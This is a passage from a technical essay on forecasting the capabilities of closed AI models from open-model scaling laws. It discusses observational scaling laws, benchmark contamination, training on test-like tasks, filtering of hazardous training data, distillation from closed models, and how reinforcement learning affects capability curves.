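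They also preregistered the fitted formulas in May 2024, by publishing them before the models they would be tested on existed. In September they checked them on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. (A small correction in July shifted some results slightly, so the formulas may not match the May versions exactly.)

The paper reports mean squared errors. Their square roots give a typical error in percentage points:

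| Task | All families on raw compute | Observational law | Observational law, newer models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Persian questions | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 | 10 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 7 | 8 |
| GSM8K, vote among five chains | 19 | 7 | 8 |

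The errors barely grew with the newer models, which is the best evidence for the method because it means the curves were not just tuned to the models the researchers already had. The largest deterioration was on GSM8K with direct answers, which the researchers describe as a bit off. On three harder benchmarks added later, the typical errors were 3 points for GPQA, 4 for BIG-Bench Hard and 5 for the hardest competition problems in MATH. Predictions from raw compute had typical errors of 5, 16 and 11 points.

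Raw compute is a weak baseline, however, because a line fitted to it ignores which family each model belongs to. A forecaster with models of many sizes in each family would fit one family at a time. Ruan and colleagues tried this with Qwen1.5 and OPT, on two tasks each, and both families extrapolated accurately on one task but not the other. The Qwen1.5 forecasts were off by about 2 points on word unscrambling and 7 on Persian questions. They conclude that fitting a single family typically requires at least five models, and that even then the result depends heavily on the set-up.

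The result that bears most directly on closed systems concerns agent tasks. Here the researchers used instruction-tuned models, including closed ones, and held out the top tenth on each of two agent benchmarks. On AgentBench, the held-out models included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The fitted formula was

P = 2.34 MMLU + 0.82 ARC + 0.32 HellaSwag + 0.54 Winogrande + 0.60 TruthfulQA − 0.42 GSM8K + 2.63 HumanEval − 6.37.

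GPT-4's June 2023 version scored 0.864, 0.963, 0.953, 0.875 and 0.590 on the first five and 0.872 on HumanEval. GSM8K has so little weight that any score on it between 80% and 100% gives a prediction of 37% to 39%. The typical error on the held-out models was 1.5 points on this benchmark and 6 on the other, AgentBoard. Programming had the largest weight for both benchmarks.

In the units of the reference family (here the chat version of Llama 2), that P corresponds to about 10²⁶ FLOP, some 120 times what Meta used for its largest Llama 2 model. McCandlish gave the same figure as an upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026, three years after GPT-4. The figure estimates how much compute Llama 2 would have needed to match GPT-4, and a forecaster who mistook it for GPT-4's own training compute would be badly wrong.

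### Where the fits failed

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes observational scaling laws as more accurate than laws based on compute or parameter count. Most of the comparisons support this, but the appendices contain several exceptions.

The predictions were least accurate on a task that asks models to transliterate text into and out of the phonetic alphabet. The typical error was 31 points, about the same as when predicting from parameter count alone (30). Ruan and colleagues suggest that their eight benchmarks do not cover the skills involved. A forecaster could not have seen the problem from the fit to the weaker models, which was accurate to within about 2 points.

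Raw compute predicted better than the observational law in two other cases. On BIG-Bench Hard with chain-of-thought prompting, its error was 6 points, compared with 10 for the observational law. The researchers think that averaging over many tasks may have smoothed out the noise that usually hurts compute-based predictions. On three-digit subtraction, with the usual limit on which models were used for the fit, the error was 5 points for compute and 18 for the observational law, although many of the models in that fit could already do the task.

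The number of components matters a great deal too:

| Components used | Typical error, GSM8K with chain of thought | Typical error, three-digit subtraction | Typical error, AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 60 | 14 |
| 2 | 9 | 60 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 17 | 22 | 13 |

The researchers chose three components partly because three performed best in most of their experiments. Results on the held-out models therefore influenced the choice of method, so the errors on those models look a little lower than a forecaster should expect. The preregistered check does not have this weakness. The table also shows that the general capability component is often a poor predictor on its own, even though it explains nearly 80% of the variance. The small components can determine the forecast, and they behave least regularly within families.

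Accuracy also depends on how far the fit is extrapolated. When the researchers held out the top fifth of models on AgentBench instead of the top tenth, the typical error rose from 1.5 points to nearly 8, and the predictions were too low. On Persian questions, where few weak models beat guessing, they varied the limit on training compute, and the three-component law did about half as well as raw compute across the whole range. The precise GPT-4 prediction was a fairly short extrapolation from the best models in the fit, and forecasting closed frontier systems from open ones may require a longer one.

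The observed scores fell inside the 95% confidence intervals. But models from the same family tend to fall on the same side of the curve, so an interval that treats all 47 models as independent will be too narrow.

### Choosing which models to test

Running a new test on 47 models is a lot of work, so Ruan and colleagues also worked out which ones to keep. They borrow a criterion from the theory of experimental design called V-optimality. Let S be the table of component values for all available models, and S_M the same table for a chosen subset. In a linear regression, the expected prediction error over all the models is proportional to

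Tr(SᵀS (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The value is small when the subset is well spread out along all three components. The researchers included or excluded whole families, which left about two million combinations of the 21, and checked every one that fitted the budget.

| Family | Range of sizes | Models to test, budget of 8 | Budget of 12 | Budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
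| Llama 2 | 7B to 70B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 | 8B to 70B | – | 2 | – |
| Mixtral | 8x7B | 1 | – | 1 |
| Phi | 1.3B to 2.7B | 2 | – | – |
| MPT | 7B to 30B | 2 | – | 2 |
| Qwen | 7B to 72B | – | – | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3B to 33B | – | 3 | 3 |
| Code Llama | 7B to 70B | – | – | 4 |
| Falcon | 1B to 180B | – | 4 | 4 |

These models are old now, and anyone starting today would rerun the search on current families. But the selections show that the criterion favours a mix of strong and weak families, including specialists such as DeepSeek-Coder, which is built for programming, and Phi, which is trained on synthetic data. A forecaster choosing by instinct would probably leave out the unusual families.

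To see how much accuracy a small budget costs, the researchers repeated the GSM8K predictions with subsets of the 47 weaker models:

| Models in the fit | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error with chain of thought (points) | 18 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

The researchers consider the trend well captured with more than eight models. Judging by the errors, 12 is a safer minimum and 20 is noticeably better. Four models cannot establish a trend, because a fit with three component weights and an intercept can pass through any four points exactly. Choosing models at random gave much larger errors on the same task, between 23 and 40 points, though the researchers made only one random draw at each size.

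The criterion also helps forecasters because it uses only the standard benchmark scores. The choice of models is therefore settled before anyone runs the new test, and nobody can drop a family afterwards for not fitting the curve. Chaudhary and colleagues' exclusion of Qwen would have been easier to defend under such a rule.

### Sloth: shared slopes and one efficiency per family

Observational scaling laws need the target model's benchmark scores, so they can't say anything about a model that no one has trained yet. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, set out to predict the scores of a larger model in a family when researchers have tested only its smallest member. They keep parameters N and tokens D in the formula. For benchmark j, family f and skill k,

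score_j = g_j + (1 − g_j) × σ(λ_j·θ + b_j)

θ_k = a_fk + β_k1 log N + β_k2 log D + β_k3 log N log D.

Here g is the score from guessing, σ is the S-shaped inverse of the logit, and λ is how much each skill contributes to each benchmark. All families share the same slopes β and differ only in a, the family's efficiency at each skill, which can be estimated from one tested model. The last term lets extra parameters help more when the model is trained on more tokens.

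Sharing slopes greatly reduces the number of parameters to estimate. With 30 families, 12 benchmarks and three skills, Sloth has 159 parameters. A model with a separate intercept for every family on every benchmark, and compute as its only input, has 396.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth by holding out all but the smallest model of one family at a time and predicting the held-out models' scores. Sloth often beat the alternatives, including a pooled compute curve like Epoch AI's and a version of Ruan and colleagues' method that predicts the components from compute. For some benchmarks, it did about as well without a family-specific term. It also predicted Llama 3 70B's HumanEval score reasonably well without having seen that model. For AgentBench, they had to drop the family term to avoid overfitting, so the term didn't help with the kind of task frontier forecasters care about most.

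The shared slopes seem at odds with the fourfold range that Ruan and colleagues found. Much of that range may come from using raw scores. Every OPT model scores close to chance on MMLU and close to zero on HumanEval, so OPT's PC1 can hardly rise, however fast its underlying ability grows. Sloth accounts for this floor by fitting an S-curve to each benchmark. The interaction between parameters and tokens explains more of the range. Pythia, trained on only 300 billion tokens at every size, has an almost flat line on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen2, trained on far more, has a steep one. The assumption of shared slopes would still fail if differences in data quality made one family improve faster than another.

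The fitted skills also complicate the idea of a single scale axis, because they depend on parameters and training tokens in different ways. The researchers named the skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, after the benchmarks that each one influences most. Reasoning depended mainly on parameters, and knowledge on both parameters and tokens. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, Sloth's best allocation for reasoning is a 31-billion-parameter model trained on 0.18 trillion tokens. For knowledge it is a 0.37-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. Both token counts are at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, so the exact numbers mean little. But if reasoning does favor larger models and knowledge favors more tokens, then predictions from scaled compute, which gives every model one number based on its loss, will be too high for small overtrained models on reasoning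 tests and too low on knowledge tests.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) models benchmark scores through a few hidden capabilities and lets families differ systematically. Its rationale is that leaving out either makes the predictions less accurate or hard to interpret.

Like other formulas of this type, Sloth requires the parameter and token counts of the model it predicts. Closed developers could use it on their own models, but they publish neither count, so an outside researcher could not use it to predict the next Claude from the current small one.

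### What a pooled curve can say about a closed system

A size sweep assumes that the closed system lies on one family's line. The pooled curve improves on this by requiring only that the system lie on a curve shared by many families, which GPT-4's agent scores suggest is often approximately true. It also doesn't require knowing the closed model's size. But the model must already exist, because the method predicts one of its scores from others. This is useful when the target test is expensive or only the developer could run it, but it doesn't predict when a capability will arrive. That requires a separate forecast of when benchmark scores will reach the required level, for instance from the trend in scores by release date.

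Forecasting when models will reach a score from the compute that one family needs is usually misleading. The GSM8K formula puts a score of 80% at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of Llama 2 compute. By the same formula, Qwen1.5 72B reached that score with about half as much compute, less than a year after Llama 2 came out. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a forecaster who treated the Llama 2 figure as the requirement would predict the score nearly six months too late, and the error would be larger for families with better data and methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits the best scores that post-trained models reach at each level of compute, and finds that in mathematics these scores kept rising over time.

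The input benchmarks have a ceiling as well. For a model with perfect scores on all seven inputs, the 2024 formulas would predict only 62% on AgentBench and 59% on AgentBoard. GPT-4 already scored at least 86% on five of the inputs in 2023. Harder benchmarks would leave more room at the top, but the weak open models that supply most of the data points score near chance on them. Mixing easy and hard tests is the obvious compromise. Ruan and colleagues found that PC1 distinguishes models across about five orders of magnitude of compute, which no single benchmark in their set could do.

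The benchmark scores for closed models are also less reliable. Ruan and colleagues ran HumanEval themselves on GPT and Claude models but took the other scores from the companies' own reports, which may use different prompts. If a developer's training data contain benchmark questions, the inflated scores carry over into the prediction. They acknowledge that their method does not account for this kind of contamination.

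Finally, pooling works only if the target tracks the general capabilities that the inputs measure. TruthfulQA scores do not track them consistently. They fall from 48% at 70 million parameters to 33% at 12 billion in the Pythia family, but rise from 38% at 0.5 billion to 60% at 72 billion in Qwen1.5. PC1 gives the test almost no weight, and no single curve from PC1 could fit both families. Evaluation awareness looks similar so far, with probe scores that rise in some families and fall in Gemma 2, so pooling would probably not fix that forecast. Before extrapolating, a researcher can test a dozen models from unlike families and check whether they fall on one curve. If they do not, a pooled curve cannot reliably predict the closed system's score.

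## How training data differ between open and closed models

Two models with the same training compute can have very different abilities if their developers trained them on different text. If the effect of this difference is constant across scales, comparing the models at one scale is enough to correct the forecast. For example, if a closed developer's data make each training operation as effective as three of Heron's, the closed model's curve has the same slope as Heron's but lies further to the left.

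Data can also change the slope, in which case no single correction works at every scale. Suppose a closed family starts on Heron's line at 6 × 10²² FLOP but gains 1.2 logits per tenfold increase in compute instead of 0.98. It would reach 80% at 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.6 × 10²⁶, which is 13 months earlier. Comparing the smallest models would not have revealed this difference.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much removing training data on a subject weakens a model in that subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on web text with and without its medical content, which stood in for dangerous knowledge because models this small show no real dangerous abilities. They then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. When they removed whole documents,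 their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual medical tokens, it did only as well as one trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, though this figure is rough because the equivalent unfiltered model would be smaller than any they trained. Both gaps grew with model size, so a correction measured on small models would be too small for large ones.

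### Benchmark questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when test questions, often with their answers, get into a model's training data. Popular benchmarks are on the public web, so this can happen by accident. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in several mathematics tests and checked how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

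| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only part of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the LiveMathBench problems, which appeared after Qwen2.5, Qwen answered 2% and Llama 1%. An ordinary size sweep would use the general version of Qwen2.5, which had memorised less than the mathematics version but still far more than Llama.

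The newer Qwen3's training data may also be contaminated. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but no sign of memorisation in Llama or OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI.

These Qwen results are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A forecaster also needs to know how memorisation changes with model size, because that determines whether the forecast is too early or too late. Suppose every Heron model had memorised the answers to 5% of the repair tasks. Without those tasks, the smallest model's score falls from 10% to 5.3% and the largest model's from 41% to 37.9%. The clean curve is steeper and reaches 80% at 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the contaminated forecast is about seven months too late, even though contamination raised every score. If the memorised share instead rises with size, at 0%, 4%, 8% and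 12% from the smallest model to the largest, the clean curve reaches 80% only at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the contaminated forecast is about 20 months too early.

The second case seems more likely for problems that are hard even for the largest model. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so outsiders can estimate a closed model's size from the text it has memorised. On easier tests, the benefit can shrink as models get larger, as it did when Meta added benchmark training questions to Llama 3's data.

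Memorised answers provide little evidence of skill. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models of several sizes whose pre-training data contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models, regardless of model size or the number of copies. A forecaster who extrapolates contaminated scores may therefore be predicting recall. If the closed model's training data contain the same questions, the forecast could be accurate even if the model lacks the skill.

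### Training on the test task

A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on similar tasks in the same format, without using any of the benchmark's questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it malpractice. For example, Alibaba included instruction data in Qwen's pre-training, and Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing their effect on benchmarks.

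The researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. They fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r.

A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log compute reaches c_e, the point of emergence, then rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

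They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it again. For MMLU, the data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. This removed more than nine-tenths of the newer models' lead on both tests:

| Test | Newer models' lead (points) | Lead after equal fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
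| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows suggest that memorised questions were not the main cause. ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability, without listing the options in the prompt. The newer models had no significant lead under that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers presented the same questions as lettered multiple choice. The newer models were apparently better at lettered multiple choice but no more knowledgeable than the older ones.

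Before the correction, every Pythia model scored near chance on MMLU, and Qwen1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2. After the correction, the three families followed similar curves. Some of Qwen1.5's apparent efficiency may therefore come from training on benchmark-like tasks. This casts doubt on some of the family differences that a pooled curve tries to account for.

Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model new skills as well as bring out existing ones. If so, fine-tuning every model on them equally would hide real differences between families. This is a serious concern for GSM8K, but less so for ARC and HellaSwag, where changing the format was enough to create the gap.

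Equal fine-tuning also made MMLU performance emerge at lower compute. The researchers tested this on the older models, which had had less practice with the task:

| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which scores leave chance (FLOP) | R² of a straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

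When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned models on the task, the point of emergence fell 23-fold, from about the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model to that of its 410-million-parameter one. Models that had appeared to lack the ability could now provide useful points on a curve. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to predict when an ability would appear in a model without special training. The curve from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead shows what models can do after training on the task, which is probably closer to what a forecaster needs if closed developers train their systems on similar tasks.

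### Hazardous material removed before release

Open models may be weaker at dangerous skills than their scale suggests. Some developers remove hazardous material from the training data because they can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

Moonshot AI has directly measured how removing training data affects a model's capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, then ran its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

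The drop from 90.5% to 81% is 0.80 logits. On a curve as steep as Heron's, that corresponds to a 6.6-fold difference in compute, or about 16 months of growth in closed training runs. But removing security data eliminated only about a quarter of the improvement over K3, measured in logits. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed this data from mid-training (a stage between pre-training and post-training) and reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks. K3.1 Pro is also built on K3, which had already been pre-trained before the data was removed.

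Filtering from the start can have a larger effect. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a four-option quiz on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself:

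| Questions | No filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| Those that other models could not guess from the options alone | 43.2% | 34.7% |

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full quiz, so the first row is weak evidence of what the models know. When the researchers scored each answer separately by its probability, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed general abilities. Across a sweep of models filtered this way, scores could look almost flat on hazardous biology and normal on everything else, and a forecaster could infer little from them about an unfiltered closed system.

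Fine-tuning does not easily correct for this. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than three times as many tokens as the MMLU correction used. A little fine-tuning can teach a model the format of a test, but not a whole field of knowledge. The filtered models did well, however, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A closed system that can search the literature may therefore perform much better than a filtered open model answering from memory.

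Closed developers filter their data too. OpenAI built filters for the closed GPT-4o and reused them to remove hazardous biology from the pre-training data of its open gpt-oss models. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. A forecaster therefore can't assume the closed model is unfiltered, and may have to compare two models with different, unknown gaps in their knowledge.

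### Skills copied from closed models

Developers of open models can also train on the outputs of closed models. This is distillation, as when Qwen's developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but here the larger model belongs to another company, which may not have given permission.

In the best-known recent case, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Forkast reports that Anthropic had already made public accusations involving about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Neither article provides evidence for estimating how much of K3's ability came from Fable. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot did not disclose the training datasets or methods when it announced the model.

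The Decoder also argues that K3's weak results on cyberattacks support the accusation. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, in a US and British government evaluation, K3 took full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. A model that learned from Fable's ordinary answers might well lack skills that Fable's safeguards keep out of those answers, but K3 could also have had less relevant training. The evaluators switched off the American closed models' safeguards for the test. NIST gives K3's overall cyber score a wider confidence interval because the score is based on this one benchmark. Zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

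Moonshot's later results also show that an open model can close much of this gap without new pre-training. After more post-training, with no data removed, the model's score on the company's own exploit test rose from 33.3% to 90.5%. It is unknown how much of that improvement, if any, depended on closed models' outputs.

An open model can copy a skill through distillation only after a closed model has it. The open family's curve then measures the compute needed to imitate the skill, which may be much less than the compute needed to develop it. This makes the estimated compute requirement too low for skills the frontier already has. Open models may also show no progress on a new skill until after a closed model has it, because they have nothing to copy before then.

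Gains from imitation may also level off near the teacher's performance. Suppose Heron learned program repair from a closed model that succeeds 60% of the time. A curve that levels off at 60% passes within about three points of all four Heron scores, almost as close as the original line, but never reaches 80%. The researcher could not determine from the Heron sweep alone which of the two to use, and could not use either to predict when the next closed system will outperform the teacher.

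### Checks before extrapolating

New questions are the most useful check for contamination. Enevoldsen and colleagues wrote 100 problem templates in each of 15 languages for a multilingual mathematics test, then generated 20 versions of each template with different details. A forecaster can run the original questions and the new versions on every size of a family and fit a curve to each set. If the curves are parallel in logits, contamination has probably not affected the slope. If the gap widens with size, the original curve is too steep. The new questions may be slightly harder, so it helps to also run both sets on a family that shows little sign of contamination. Private questions serve the same purpose as long as they are not leaked.

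The partial-question test takes less work because it needs no new questions. But it can miss a model that learned from paraphrases, which may answer correctly without being able to reproduce the original wording. Searching the training data has a similar weakness. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that reworded test questions get past filters that look for matching strings, and that questions can leak through datasets derived from a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items by exact wording, near-duplicates and meaning.

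Only someone with the training data can search them for the source of an odd result, which is a strong reason for forecasters to include model families that publish theirs. Enevoldsen and colleagues used OLMo 2 and 3, Apertus and EuroLLM for this purpose. The three projects' data are roughly 90%, 40% and 50% English, respectively. Published data matter even more for probe-based sweeps, such as those on evaluation awareness, because Michaelov and colleagues conclude that weights alone are not always enough to explain a model's internal mechanisms. However, families with published data are not necessarily more like Claude or GPT than Qwen is.

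Giving every model the same fine-tuning before testing is worthwhile whenever the test has an unusual format or the model families differ in how much they were trained on similar tasks. The forecaster should fit curves to the scores from both before and after fine-tuning. If the two sets of scores give similar forecast dates, differences in that training probably matter little. If the dates differ by a year or more, the forecaster has to decide whether the closed model will have had such training, and should publish both dates.

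For hazardous skills, the best evidence comes from pairs of models that differ only in whether the developer filtered the training data. O'Brien and colleagues released such models, so researchers can test how much a new skill depends on the removed material. These models all have 6.9 billion parameters, but Rathi and Radford found that the effect of filtering grows with scale. A forecaster would need filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes to estimate how steeply an unfiltered closed model's hazardous skills might rise with scale.

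## How post-training and inference compute break the link to size

Kimi K3's score on Moonshot's exploit test rose from 33.3% to 90.5% without any new pre-training. On a line as steep as Heron's, an improvement that large would take about a thousand times as much pre-training compute, or five years of growth if compute quadruples each year.

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at the tasks it practises. It also teaches the model to reason at length before answering, which helps it make good use of more inference compute (the computation spent on each question). Tools let the model run code or search the web, and agent software runs it in a loop, feeding back the result of each action until the task is finished. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how companies training leading models shifted from scaling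 up pre-training, which they did until 2023, to applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pre-trained models. METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss in 2026 suggests that pre-training has picked up again since, so closed systems now gain from both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Many families come in several versions, and a forecaster must choose which to sweep. Base models have had only pre-training. Instruction-tuned models have also learned to follow requests, and reasoning models have learned to think at length before answering.

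| Models tested | What differs between sizes | Most useful for forecasting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Pre-training | Knowledge, and loss on a chosen text | Few signs of skills that post-training brings out |
| Instruction-tuned | Pre-training and the developer's tuning, often with distillation at small sizes | Short answers from a later model with the same recipe | No long reasoning |
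| Reasoning | Pre-training, tuning and reinforcement learning | Mathematics, programming and agent work at a stated token limit | Unknown and unequal amounts of reinforcement learning |

Choosing the wrong kind of model can affect a forecast more than any choice of curve, as the gap between general-purpose and reasoning models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard showed.

Base models still help predict the results of post-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models with lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning to 0.99 at 10²⁰. Models pre-trained on more data also improved faster.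 The researchers found the same pattern in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't erase the effect of pre-training when every model gets the same recipe and amount of it. The link to size breaks when developers use different recipes and amounts, as they do for Qwen and Claude.

Repeated sampling from a base model gives another hint of what reinforcement learning can achieve, because the training often makes a rare success common. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 3 model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). Most often, training raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training Qwen on mathematics raised the single-attempt success rate from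 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The problems a base model can solve in a thousand attempts are thus a rough guide to what it could solve after reinforcement learning, though training can also add problems outside that set.

### The best score that a given amount of pre-training allows

Because post-training varies so much, Zhang and colleagues estimate the attainable score, rather than the average, for a given amount of pre-training compute. They define this capability boundary as the score that 98% of post-trained models with that compute fall at or below.

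Researchers used about 5,000 existing evaluations, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran open models through a common procedure until March 2025. They evaluated more than 2,000 further models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, with the same procedure. Many entries are modified versions of the same base model. More than 600 in the main data set build on Llama 3 8B alone, so the data show what many teams achieved from identical pre-training.

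The boundary is an S-curve in z, the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute:

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here σ is the logistic function, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The slope β can't be negative. To place the curve near the top of the scores, the fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02). These penalties balance when 2% of the models lie above the curve.

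The single best score is simpler to use, but it tends to rise as more people submit models, even if methods stay the same. It is also sensitive to outliers. One modified Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, while the next best model on the same base scored 8%.

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the boundary on each period and counted how many models from the next period exceeded it. The table shows these results and the scores attainable at 10²⁴ FLOP, which they estimated from all periods together.

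| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable at 10²⁴ FLOP | Gain from post-training | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Large | Some movement |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied difficult tasks | 70% | Small | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across subjects | 56% | Small | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Large | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Small | Stable |
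| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Small | Stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models under the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is lenient on one side, because coverage can't exceed 100% and a boundary that was much too high would miss by only two points. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The test shows that the boundary held over time, but only within the range of compute that both periods shared, so it provides no evidence about extrapolating to larger models.

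The scoring method probably explains part of the stability. The leaderboard scored the four stable benchmarks by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, without letting it reason first, whereas on MATH and IFEval the model writes out a response. Comparing probabilities this way can't measure gains from longer reasoning, so the stable boundaries may not hold for closed systems that reason before they answer.

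Zhang and colleagues also looked at closed frontier models whose training compute is known. An S-curve fitted these models' GPQA scores about as well as a more flexible curve did, which suggests that the same shape works for closed models. But the researchers fitted the curve to the frontier models' own scores, so the result doesn't show that an open family's boundary would have predicted those scores. On MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME, a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, frontier models with more training compute did no better.

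Leaked questions could have produced some of the progress in mathematics. To check this, the researchers compared models released before and after the AIME 2025 problems became public on 6 February 2025:

logit(AIME 2025) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released afterwards, otherwise 0)

A positive γ means that later models did better on AIME than their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems, would predict. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so modest contamination remains possible. The test would miss contamination if the later models had memorised more of MATH-500 as well, because that would raise their predicted AIME scores.

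### How scores rise with reinforcement learning

Pre-training compute affects a score over many orders of magnitude, but a single run of reinforcement learning can use up most of its potential within one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor) on the subject and fitted

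R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is now the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. With B = 2, roughly the value for the paper's recommended recipe, a ninefold increase in compute takes the model from 10% to 90% of the possible gain.

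The formula worked well for a fixed model and recipe. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training on an 8-billion-parameter model closely matched its results up to 100,000. But the ceiling depended on details that an outsider would not know. In one experiment, computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Some recipes that looked better at first ended up worse.

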